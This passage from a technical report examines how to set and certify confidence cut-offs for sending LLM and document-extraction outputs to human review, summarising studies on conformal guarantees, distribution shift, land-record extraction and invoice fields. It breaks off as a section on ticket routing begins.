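An input-dependent threshold can be certified too, because it is a fixed threshold on a corrected score. One certificate for the cut-off on that score covers the overall error rate. Certification requires cases that the developer has not used to fit the correctness model or to decide whether to adopt it.

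### What certification costs

Certified thresholds are stricter, and some models lose far more coverage than others. With 1,000 calibration cases and a promise of 99% accuracy, Brom and Weigang obtained these results:

| Model and language of the requests | Measured rate: promise broken | Measured rate: coverage | Learn then Test: promise broken | Learn then Test: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
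| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 40.8% | 95.3% | 1.9% | 85.1% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 38.6% | 84.8% | 1.4% | 33.8% |
| Laya, English version, English | 53.3% | 50.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Jev loses so much because it gives about three quarters of its answers a probability of exactly 1.00. If that group fails the test, no stricter cut-off is available, so every request goes to review.

Some developers try to recover coverage by testing every threshold at the full 5% and keeping the loosest one that passes, even if a stricter one failed. Brom and Weigang tested a rule of this kind, with a slightly more lenient bound. For one version of Laya, it raised coverage from 21.4% to 34.4%, but it broke the promise in 3.4% of the draws instead of 1.2%. Over all 190 combinations, it clearly exceeded the permitted 5% only once, and Learn then Test never did. The shortcut often works, but it has no guarantee.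 *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a related rule, meant to limit the average error rate, exceeds its limit. Such failures are possible because the error rate doesn't always rise as the threshold gets looser.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied certification to seven open language models. The score was semantic entropy, based on ten answers to each question. The researchers split the questions in half at random 100 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. Some of their results on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, were:

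| Model | Error rate without abstention | Splits with no threshold for a 5% limit | Coverage at a 5% limit, where a threshold existed | Coverage at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 of 100 | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 of 100 | 71.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 of 100 | 23.8% | 51.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 of 100 | 29.9% | 56.7% |

LLaMA made more errors than the larger Qwen model but could answer more questions under the 5% limit. Its score must therefore have separated its right answers from its wrong ones better at that level. With Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler and looser, six of the seven models had no threshold for a 5% limit in any split.

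Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a version that divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. Their printed algorithm omits the division. They justify the omission by citing fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm continues. A company that wants the guarantee should therefore use the version in the proof or stop at the first failure.

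### Why rare inputs get strict thresholds

Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 accepted cases without an error, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. If a company makes this promise for ten groups and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, each bound may fail only 0.5% of the time. Each group then needs 528 accepted cases without an error, or 5,280 in total. If the company used 299 per group instead, the chance that all ten bounds hold could be as low as 0.95^10, or about 60%.

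These numbers assume one threshold per group, fixed in advance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests 101 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction. For a 1% limit, that correction would raise the minimum for a single group from 299 to 758.

Even a good system often fails the check when it is run on the minimum number of cases. If the system's true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of no errors in 299 cases is only 22%. To pass with one error, the company needs 473 accepted cases, and with two it needs 628.

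A rare or new kind of input therefore gets a strict threshold even if it is easy, because little is known about it. Suppose a new supplier sends clear invoices and the system reads the first 100 totals correctly. The upper bound on the error rate is still 3.0%, so no threshold can meet a 1% limit and every invoice goes to review. After only 20 correct totals, the bound is 13.9%. Brom and Weigang saw the same effect when they set a separate threshold for each of 59 predicted intents, with about 17 calibration cases per intent. With a target of 99% accuracy, the rule based on a bound accepted nothing, while thresholds based on measured rates missed the target in 34% to 85% of trials.

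The promise requires this strictness, but a company that only wants to minimise costs may not need it. After 100 correct totals, a reasonable estimate of the new supplier's error rate is about 1%. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, accepting a total costs about 0.2 reviews on average, while checking it costs one. Accepting these totals therefore minimises expected cost, even though the company cannot yet promise with 95% confidence that at most 1% are wrong.

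The strict threshold can also be temporary. While every invoice from the new supplier goes to review, the company gets a label for each one, including those with high scores. Once it has enough labels, it can certify a looser threshold.

### What can one guarantee for a single input?

A customer may care less about the average error rate than about whether the system is reliable for their own invoice. Much of the theory on this question concerns conformal prediction, the method from the first section. It keeps every answer that makes a new case look typical enough, using a cut-off based on the calibration cases. This guarantees that the set of answers contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

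Under such an average guarantee, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). The strongest alternative would be a 95% guarantee for each individual patient.

No useful method can give that guarantee without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains an exact copy of the new input, so the data cannot rule out that the system behaves differently there. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues cite a proof that a valid method would need intervals of infinite average length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general result that the set would have to include each possible answer,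 however implausible, at least 95% of the time.

For abstention, the closest result comes from Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a company wants a 95% confidence interval for the chance that the answer to a new input is right. Even if the interval only has to be correct on average over new inputs, it cannot become precise without further assumptions. If the true chance is the same for every input, Barber's formula gives these minimum lengths, however much data the company has:

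| True chance of a right answer | Minimum average length of the interval |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.10 |

Suppose every answer at one company has a 95% chance of being right, while at another company 95% of inputs always get a right answer and the other 5% always get a wrong one, with no visible pattern to which inputs fail. If no input ever occurs twice, the two companies' data look the same. A valid interval for the chance that a given answer is right must therefore usually include 0.95, in case the data came from the first company, and either 0 or 1, in case they came from the second.

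The result is less severe when inputs repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that the intervals can shrink if the inputs take few enough distinct values, even when most of those values are missing from the data. They cannot shrink once the number of values far exceeds the square of the number of labelled cases. A company that describes each invoice only by its supplier, type and scan quality can therefore learn something about each combination, though not about each invoice.

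A guarantee for every sufficiently large group is also too demanding if the groups can be chosen freely. Barber and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One way to achieve this is to require 99.5% overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. They prove that no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

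### Guarantees for chosen groups and changes

A company can get useful guarantees if it names the groups in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, so that the prediction sets contain the right answer at the promised rate in every group. Abstention can work the same way, with a separate certified threshold for each group. These guarantees still hold when the mix of inputs changes, because if errors stay below 1% in every group, they stay below 1% in any mixture of those groups. A single threshold lacks this protection. In one test in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, changing the mix of easy and hard questions caused a single threshold to exceed the error limit in 47% of trials.

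Accepted answers can be wrong more often than the guarantee for sets allows. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues study systems that choose between two labels and accept an answer only when the set contains exactly one. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the errors occur in the other sets. If 5% of all sets miss the correct label, 40% contain both labels and none are empty, the error rate among accepted answers is 0.05/0.60 = 8.3%.

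Groups can overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, lets the developer choose a class of possible changes in the inputs, such as a larger share of blurred scans or of invoices from a certain region. The method then fits a cut-off that varies with the input and keeps the promised guarantee under every change in the class.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the developer must still know which changes to expect. The stronger guarantee can also lead to larger sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to changes in both inputs and labels. The main part of its error margin grows with the square root of the ratio of groups to calibration cases, so a developer with four times as many groups needs about four times as many cases to keep that part the same size. The margin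 is also larger for rarer groups.

If the company knows how the inputs have changed, it can reweight the calibration cases. Each case is weighted by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) presents this method.

For example, suppose a calibration set contains 900 clean invoices and 100 smudged ones, but half of all new invoices are smudged. Each clean invoice gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each smudged one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 0.5% of the clean totals and 3% of the smudged ones are wrong, weighting raises the estimated error rate from 0.75% to 1.75%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because half of the total weight falls on 100 invoices.

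Reweighting assumes that the inputs have changed but their relationship to the answers has not (*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, 2024). It cannot help with a layout that never appears in the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

### Why a new source breaks the guarantee

Without such corrections, certification assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A random sample of last month's invoices satisfies this if next month's invoices come from the same suppliers in the same proportions. If a new supplier joins next month, its invoices can only come after the calibration set, so not every order is equally likely and the guarantee no longer applies.

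A threshold's promise can fail after even a small change in the requests. When Brom and Weigang tested their thresholds on new requests from other parts of the same dataset, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%. A promise of 99% accuracy among accepted answers then failed in 30% of the draws, even with Learn then Test.

They also set a threshold for Jev on 1,000 English requests and applied it to 1,000 different requests in each of 51 other languages and regional variants. The promise of 95% accuracy held in only eight of the 51. In English, the accepted answers were 96.2% accurate, which left a margin of 1.2 percentage points. The promise held wherever accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and failed everywhere else. Jev's calibration error stayed low in every language, at 0.030 or less, so checking it would not have revealed the failures.

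Ordinary typing errors in 10% of the words, along with other small changes, had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy on English requests from 96.1% to 94.8%, and a threshold set on clean text then broke the 95% promise in 75% of the trials. Documents can change in similar ways, and the next section includes a test of a certified threshold on land records.

### Checks after launch

Since a certificate covers only cases like those in the calibration set, a company has to keep measuring after launch. It should report the error rate and coverage for each group, with an upper bound on each error rate. An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group, and a low error rate in a group may only mean that the system accepts few of its cases.

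To check whether an input-dependent threshold is worthwhile, the company should compare it with a global threshold at equal coverage, because any threshold can reduce errors by accepting fewer cases. Suppose a varying threshold for Jev had an error rate of 0.6% at 72.8% coverage. It would be worse than the global cut-off of 1.00, which had an error rate of 0.5% at the same coverage, even though it would have a lower error rate than the global cut-off of 0.97, at 0.7%.

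Published comparisons often don't show whether grouped thresholds make fewer errors than a single global threshold at the same coverage. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, grouped thresholds reduced a small Qwen model's error rate on school science questions from 7.0% to 1.8%, but also reduced its coverage from 84.9% to 47.8%. A stricter global threshold would have reduced errors too, and the paper doesn't report the error rate for a global threshold at 47.8% coverage.

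Comparing two thresholds at equal coverage requires labels only for the cases that one accepts and the other doesn't. Suppose each threshold accepts 7,000 of 10,000 invoices, and 6,700 of these are the same. Any errors in those 6,700 count equally against both, so the company only has to check the 300 invoices that the first threshold alone accepts and the 300 that the second alone accepts. If the first group contains 12 errors and the second contains 5, the second threshold lets through seven fewer errors with the same amount of review.

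The company also has to check a random sample of automatic answers to estimate their error rate. Reviewers normally see only the cases that fell below the threshold. If 30% of the answers in those cases are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers could be 0.1% or 5%. In their simulations of changing data, Brom and Weigang therefore had a random 5% of accepted answers labelled, and used only these labels to detect a rise in errors.

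Both kinds of label are useful for choosing a new threshold, but they need different weights. If 5% of accepted answers are audited, each audited answer represents 20 accepted ones, so it should get 20 times the weight of a reviewed case.

Audits detect problems slowly. If 5% of accepted answers are audited, it takes 5,980 accepted answers to collect 299 audited ones, and 105,600 to collect 528 in each of ten groups. In the simulations, each window of 500 requests produced about 25 audited answers. Even if all 25 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3%. An automatic rule that retrained the model when the audit showed a broken promise typically took 1,924 requests to react after new topics appeared, and 2,792 after some labels changed their meaning. A company can shorten the delay by auditing a larger share of answers from new or high-risk groups, as long as it samples at random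 within each group and weights the results to account for the different audit rates.

Recertifying the threshold in every window led to fewer failures than keeping the old one, but did not eliminate them. After new topics appeared, accuracy among accepted answers was below the promised 95% in 37% of windows, compared with 94% for a system that never changed. After labels changed their meaning, the figures were 21% and 96%. Recertifying required 302 labels per 1,000 requests in the first case and 572 in the second, because the stricter thresholds sent many more requests to review.

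## What does the evidence from document extraction show?

Document-extraction software usually gives a confidence score for each value it reads, so a company can set a different cut-off for each field. The usual reason for doing so is the cost of an error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives such cut-offs from the loss L caused by an error, the cost c of a review, and the chance r that a value is still wrong after review. If q is the chance that the extracted value is right, accepting it costs (1 − q) × L on average and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is cheaper when

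q < 1 − r − c/L.

This is Chow's rule with the reviewers' mistakes written out. They matter most for expensive errors, as two fields from an earlier example show:

| Field | Loss from an error, in reviews | Cut-off if reviewers are perfect | Cut-off if 1% of values stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | 200 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Phone number | 4 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The acceptable chance of error triples for the account number, from 0.5% to 1.5%, but hardly changes for the phone number. If people leave 1% of account numbers wrong, there is no point in sending them one that is already 99% likely to be right.

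Lonkar also warns that a score must refer to the decision the company is making. A model can assign high confidence to every digit in an amount and still put the amount in the debit column instead of the credit column.

The paper contains no measurements, and its rule assumes calibrated scores, which products don't always supply. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.781 in a pilot on credit card statements from a single issuer, although auditors found the extracted values correct. With that average, a cut-off of 0.95 would have sent at least 17% of the values to review unnecessarily.

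### One cut-off in 15 villages

Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test a single cut-off in detail in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*. They trained a small model to draft records from scanned pages of handwritten land registers in Bangladesh. On an index page, the model reads the number of a land record and a list of plot numbers. One wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record.

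People review every page, but the cut-off determines how closely. A field's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token (a short piece of text) in it, and a page's confidence is that of its least confident field. If a page's confidence is at least 0.99 and no validation rule has raised a warning, a reviewer does a quick check, comparing the values with the scan and confirming them with one key. Other pages get a full review, field by field. A second person approves every record.

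Munim and colleagues tested the cut-off, without the validation rules, on 15 villages that were absent from the training data. The model read 86.8% of the index pages without any error. The cut-off passed 52.8% of pages to the quick check, and 99.3% of those were entirely right, with 19 errors in 2,702 pages. They also tried other cut-offs. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| Cut-off | Pages passed | Accuracy of passed pages | Villages below 99% | Wrong pages sent to full review | Wrong pages passed, about |
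|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 98.6% | 7 of 15 | 92.0% | 54 |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 7 of 15 | 95.4% | 31 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 5 of 15 | 97.2% | 19 |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 99.7% | 3 of 15 | 99.0% | 7 |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 99.9% | 1 of 15 | 99.9% | 1 |

As the confidence threshold rises, each further error takes more reviews to catch. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 takes about 50 more full reviews for each additional wrong page caught, and raising it from 0.995 to 0.999 takes about 240.

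At a cut-off of 0.99, the accuracy of passed pages was between 96.0% and 98.9% in five villages. Chance alone could produce roughly this result, so it may not justify stricter cut-offs there. Three of the five villages had fewer than 60 passed pages, so one wrong page was enough to put them below 99%. Even a village with the average 180 passed pages would fall below 99% about 36% of the time if its true error rate were the overall 0.7%. This comparison is approximate because the villages differ in size.

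The share of pages passed varied far more, from 16.7% in one village to 87.6% in another. A good score should produce this kind of variation under a fixed cut-off, because more pages should go to full review where the writing is harder to read.

The same pattern appears across fields, where the difference in difficulty affected coverage almost exclusively. In a second task, the system extracted full records, including the owners' names and addresses. These owner details run to about 150 characters and were exactly right on only 31.3% of pages. With a cut-off of 0.99 for every field, 0.6% of the owner details passed, compared with 88.1% of the entries for the owner's share. Among the values that passed, 98.4% of the owner details and 99.6% of the share entries were correct. The lower figure reflects one error in about 63 pages.

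### Cut-offs chosen in other villages

Munim and colleagues had picked 0.99 after looking at pages from some of the test villages. To rule out an unfair advantage, they also chose cut-offs without using the villages they would be tested on. They used either the lowest cut-off with a measured accuracy of 99%, or the lowest one certified to have at most 1% errors by Learn then Test, the method described earlier:

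| How the cut-off was chosen | Cut-off | Pages passed | Accuracy | Villages below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the developers | 0.99 | 52.8% | 99.3% | 5 of 15 |
| Measured on 14 separate villages | 0.965 | 70.2% | 98.7% | 7 of 15 |
| Certified on 14 separate villages | 0.989 | 54.5% | 99.2% | 5 of 15 |
| Measured on the other 14 test villages | Varies | 63.9% | 98.8% | 7 of 15 |
| Certified on the other 14 test villages | Varies | 10.9% | 99.1% | Not reported |

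Both cut-offs based on measured accuracy missed the 99% target in new villages. The separate villages were also somewhat more favourable, with errors in 0.3% of passed pages at a cut-off of 0.99, compared with 0.7% in the test villages.

The certified cut-offs met the target overall, but their coverage depended heavily on which villages supplied the labels. When the labels came from the other test villages, the certified rule passed no pages in seven villages. The certificate also assumes that pages are independent, although pages from one village share handwriting, and it does not guarantee that any single village will meet the target.

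Munim and colleagues advise starting each new village with a stricter cut-off and auditing its quick-checked pages, but they did not test this advice. In a timing study with four operators, checking the model's drafts of index pages was 3.3 times as fast as typing when pages got a quick check and 2.9 times as fast when they got a full review. A stricter start would therefore probably add little time on index pages. On full records the figures were 4.7 and 1.9, so unnecessary full reviews waste more time.

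Relaxing the cut-off later would be harder. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 pages that pass the cut-off without an error. The 143 villages in the data average 358 index pages, so most would be finished before reaching that number. An audit could still expose a serious problem, since 60 audited pages have a 95% chance of containing at least one error if the true error rate is 5%.

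### Does page quality add information?

A blurred page justifies a stricter cut-off only if the blur helps predict errors beyond what the confidence score already predicts. Kumar (2026) studied this in *Beyond Logprobs* using ExtractConf, a model that estimates whether extracted fields are correct. GPT-4o reads each document twice. In one reading it has to fill in every field on a list, which makes it more likely to invent values for absent fields. In the other it lists whatever values it finds and tends to overlook inconspicuous ones.

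ExtractConf compares the two readings. It also uses the token probabilities, the output of a separate text-recognition program, the location of each value and the sharpness of the image around it. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields from invoices and tested it on 267:

| Information used | AUROC | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, no training | 0.705 | 14.5% |
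| Confidence stated by the model, no training | 0.692 | 14.6% |
| Agreement among five answers, no training | 0.744 | 13.8% |
| Trained on token probabilities | 0.880 | 7.6% |
| Trained on text recognition | 0.896 | 7.9% |
| Trained on agreement between the two readings | 0.828 | 10.2% |
| Trained on location and sharpness | 0.814 | 10.3% |
| Trained on everything | 0.928 | 4.3% |

Most of the improvement in AUROC, 0.175 out of 0.223, came from a model that used no information about the page. Its inputs were the average, minimum and spread of the token probabilities in both readings, and the type of field. A company that has used only the average probability can therefore gain a lot without measuring its scans.

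The result for text recognition is harder to interpret, because the AUROC of 0.896 doesn't show how much page quality contributes by itself. Some of the features describe legibility, such as the recognition program's confidence in the words around the value. Others record whether the extracted value appears in the recognised text at all. This check on the answer can reveal an invented value even on a clean page.

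The test is also small. About 71 of the 267 extractions were wrong, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.04 in either direction, and the difference between 0.880 and 0.896 may be due to chance. Kumar's claim of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage must be a mistake, because only 73.3% of the test fields were right. Even a perfect ranking by confidence would reach only 73.3/80 = 91.6%.

Kumar then applied ExtractConf to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it. Its AUROC fell to 0.858, and its calibration error was 0.237. Recalibration on labelled receipts cut that error to 0.025. The ranking of fields carried over to receipts much better than the confidence values did, so a cut-off chosen on the invoices would have been wrong for the receipts. Kumar gives no figure for plain token probabilities on the receipts, so it is unclear how much of ExtractConf's advantage over them remained.

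The best way to summarise token probabilities also varies between document collections. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduces ConfBench, a test collection of more than 70,000 values extracted from 1,346 versions of documents damaged in 20 controlled ways. Across seven models, the probability of a value's first token was consistently a better guide to whether the value was correct than the average over its tokens. On the Bengali index pages, the average was better than the first token, with an AUROC of 0.927 against 0.525, and the minimum reached 0.946. Munim and colleagues explain that a misread digit is often not the first one. A company should compare these summaries on its own fields before it adds rules for page quality.

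ConfBench also showed that models gave more accurate confidence estimates when they received both the image and the recognised text. Recalibrating each model corrected the scale of its scores but left their ranking unchanged, as the theory predicts.

### Does a familiar layout add information?

Researchers at the Singaporean bank OCBC built a measure of familiarity into their confidence score. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, check whether an extracted value is in the place where that field normally appears:

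1. Divide the page into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and mark the cells that contain text.
2. Find the 50 stored pages whose marked cells overlap most with these.
3. Measure the position of the value relative to the nearest label, in multiples of the label's height.
4. Start with an estimate of where this field appears across all stored documents. Narrow it using the positions on the similar pages, with more weight on the more similar ones.
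5. Score the value by how probable its position is under this estimate.

If the system finds no similar page, step 4 leaves the general estimate unchanged. That estimate is wide because the field appears in many places across layouts, so the position gives little evidence for or against the value.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini was asked for the issue date of a broadcast confirmation and returned the date the page was printed, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The printed date was legible, but it was in the footer, where issue dates rarely appear, and the system gave it a score of 0.083.

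That final score comes from a correctness model, which combines the layout evidence with image quality, agreement with recognised text, format checks and agreement with a second model. This table shows what share of fields the system could approve with at most 10% errors when Qwen3.6-27B extracted the values. The ceiling is calculated from Qwen's accuracy:

| Documents | Qwen's stated confidence | Combined score | Ceiling for Qwen's answers | Combined score, choosing between Qwen and Gemini |
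|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 39.3% | 57.4% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 72.3% |
| Advertising order forms | 2.9% | 60.5% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

Gemini's stated confidence did slightly better in one case, at 7.0%, so the overall improvement was from at most 7% to between 49% and 72%. Part of the improvement comes from better answers, because in the last column the system can keep whichever model's value scores higher. Stated confidence is also a weak baseline. The experiment didn't include token probabilities or a correctness model without the layout features, so it doesn't show how much familiarity added.

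Jin and colleagues report that the effective number of similar layouts had the widest influence on the combined score in all three collections, and that a low number reduced the score. Reducing the score for unfamiliar layouts has the same effect as setting a stricter threshold for them, as explained earlier. But a model can rely heavily on a feature and still perform almost as well without it.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the cut-off varies with familiarity. It describes familiarity as the variable that "indexes the calibration regime", which suggests separate cut-offs for familiar and unfamiliar layouts. But the system described in the method section accepts a field whenever the combined score reaches a single cut-off, chosen to limit the overall error rate.

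A system could meet a limit on its overall error rate and still make many errors on new layouts. If fields from new layouts made up 5% of the approved fields and 40% of them were wrong, they would add only two percentage points to the overall error rate. Jin and colleagues mention sorting the real invoices into groups by familiarity, but report no error rates for the groups. Their claim that new templates go to a person instead of being wrongly approved is therefore untested. They also split the data by document, so the correctness model may have trained on the same layouts it was tested on.

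### A stricter cut-off on unfamiliar forms

Error rates for unfamiliar documents are available from another system. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, left the extraction to Gemini 3 Flash and used a smaller model to find where on the page each value came from. A correctness model then estimated the chance that the value was right, using the smaller model's token probabilities and internal activations, along with text recognition. They trained it on two large document collections and tested it on other documents from those collections and on two kinds of form it had never seen:

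| Documents | All values right | Accepted at 0.50 | Accuracy at 0.50 | Accepted at 0.90 | Accuracy at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 60.0% | 62% | 88.4% | 45% | 94.5% |
| Shareholding notices | 77.2% | 74% | 81.7% | 34% | 81.9% |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 86.4% | 49% | 95.4% | 16% | 97.7% |

On the shareholding notices, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.90 sent another 40% of the values to review, but accuracy among the accepted values rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers would have found about as many errors by picking 40% of the values at random. The correctness model's AUROC was 0.940 on familiar documents but only 0.611 on these notices, so a high score was only weak evidence that a value was correct.

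A stricter cut-off can even reduce accuracy. Harikrishnan and colleagues also tried a simpler correctness model based only on text recognition. On the shareholding notices, raising its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 80.8%.

Unfamiliar forms are not always a problem. At a cut-off of 0.90, accuracy was higher on the foreign-agent registrations than on familiar documents, but only about 80 values passed, of which about two were wrong. The same cut-off was arguably too strict for this kind of form.

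Labels from the new source helped far more. The researchers also predicted whether the smaller model had found the right place on the page. For this task, they continued training the correctness model on about 120 labelled fields from each new kind of form, and the AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. The internal activations still contained the relevant information, but the pattern that signalled an error had changed. The gain may be different when predicting whether the values themselves are correct.

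The results on land records are more encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.946 in new villages. Those villages were in the same district as the training data and used the same kind of register. An invoice from a new supplier is probably more like a register from a new village than like an entirely new type of form, but only labelled examples can confirm this.

### Several cut-offs or a better score?

Separate cut-offs and a corrected score are equivalent in theory, but each separate cut-off must be estimated from a smaller set of labelled cases. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, compared the two approaches on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Automatic marking counted only 49.0% of the fields as right.

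Gurram sorted the fields into thirds by a support score, which measured how clearly each value could be traced to one place on the receipt, and gave each third its own cut-off. A value with a perfect match in a single place scored 1. If it matched eight places equally well, as a bare "2" might, it scored one eighth.

The test used two confidence scores. The simple one was a weighted combination of five signals, including the model's stated confidence and the support score. The learned one used decision trees, which can treat the same signal differently for different kinds of field. The table shows the share of fields accepted with a limit of 10% errors. "On average" means that the rule aims to meet the limit on average, and "certified" that it uses a version of Learn then Test:

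| Documents | Confidence score | Limit | One cut-off | Three cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Simple | On average | 13.4% | 21.8% |
| Receipts | Simple | Certified | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Receipts | Learned | On average | 31.8% | 30.7%, with 10.3% errors |
| Forms | Simple | Certified | 28.0% | 14.9% |

Separate cut-offs helped the simple score on receipts because the same score corresponded to different error rates in different groups. With a single cut-off, the error rate in one group was 18 percentage points away from the 10% target. On a collection of forms, where 67.6% of fields were right, the largest gap was three points. Separate cut-offs therefore had little to correct, and splitting the calibration data to set them nearly halved coverage.

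The learned score already reflected the differences. Using it with one cut-off led to far more fields being accepted than using the simple score with three, and adding separate cut-offs made the results slightly worse. When Gurram removed field type from the learned score and used it to set cut-offs instead, coverage fell from 32.6% to 25.0%.

Separate cut-offs by support helped when Sonnet extracted the fields, but brought no clear benefit when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5-14B extracted them from the same receipts. Those two models' stated confidence was much less informative than Sonnet's.

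Any of these cut-offs can look safer than it is because fields on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together. Gurram estimates that this roughly halves the amount of evidence, so certifying a 1% error limit would take about 600 accepted fields without an error instead of 299. Adjusting for this reduced certified coverage on the receipts from 17.1% to 14.0%. A stricter method that treats each receipt as one case accepted only 6.0% on average, and nothing in 19 of 40 random splits of the data.

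Reusing data can also push the error rate above the limit. When Gurram trained a score and chose its cut-off on the same fields, 12.7% of the accepted values were wrong despite the 10% limit, and the error rate exceeded it in 95% of the splits. With separate data for the two steps, the error rate was 9.2%.

### Tasks and languages

The reliability of a confidence score also depends on the task the model performs on a document. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of confidence score on five open models that answered questions about financial charts and documents. Four of the scores came from correctness models trained only on ordinary photographs, so the financial images were unlike their training data.

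The confidence scores worked best when the model only had to look something up. For reading printed text, the best score had an AUROC of nearly 0.80. For describing an image, almost all were at 0.69 or below, and for judging whether a statement was true or false, most were near 0.50, which is no better than chance. A stricter cut-off doesn't help there, so the company has to use the average accuracy on the task to decide whether to accept all the answers or review them all.

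One collection sets the same types of task in English and Chinese. For each model, this table gives its accuracy and the largest share of answers that a company could accept with at most 20% errors, using P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true:

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accepted, English | Accepted, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.9% | 56.8% | 52.8% | 43.7% |
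| InternVL3.5-14B | 52.3% | 53.3% | 42.3% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.9% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 35.4% | 28.7% | 5.5% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0% |

Qwen and InternVL each had about the same accuracy in both languages, but the share of their answers that could be accepted was 7 to 9 percentage points lower in Chinese. Checking accuracy in each language would not have revealed this gap. Gemma was much less accurate in Chinese, and no cut-off on P(True) could keep its errors in that language within the limit.

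The AUROC of P(True) was lower in Chinese than in English for four of the five models, but when the results from all five were pooled, it was higher in Chinese (0.774) than in English (0.737). Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute this reversal to mixing models of very different accuracy. A score can get a high pooled AUROC by separating strong models from weak ones, which doesn't help a company that uses only one model.

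A cut-off shared between models has the same weakness. On a collection of chart questions, one correctness model could accept only 1.0% of answers at the 20% limit when all five models shared a cut-off. When Qwen had its own cut-off, 94.4% of its answers could be accepted. A company that changes models should therefore set its cut-off again, even if the documents stay the same.

These shares are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best cut-off using the same questions they tested it on. Many companies would also want a tighter limit than 20%. At 5%, using P(True) meant accepting no Chinese answers from any of the five models. In English, it meant accepting 10.3% of InternVL's answers and none from the other four models.

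## What does the evidence from ticket routing show?

Unlike document-extraction software, which looks for a value printed on the page, a ticket router chooses from a list of queues that the organisation drew up, so the right answer can change when the organisation changes. A few queues usually receive most of the tickets. Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann studied about 12,000 support tickets from business-to-business banking in *From POC to production* (Swiss Conference on Data Science, 2026). The largest of the 78 queues had more than 1,400 tickets, and about half had fewer than 100. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018) describes companies that rename, split or merge queues at short notice. The mix of tickets can also change within an hour, for example when a login service fails and hundreds of customers report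 it.

### One cut-off on real tickets

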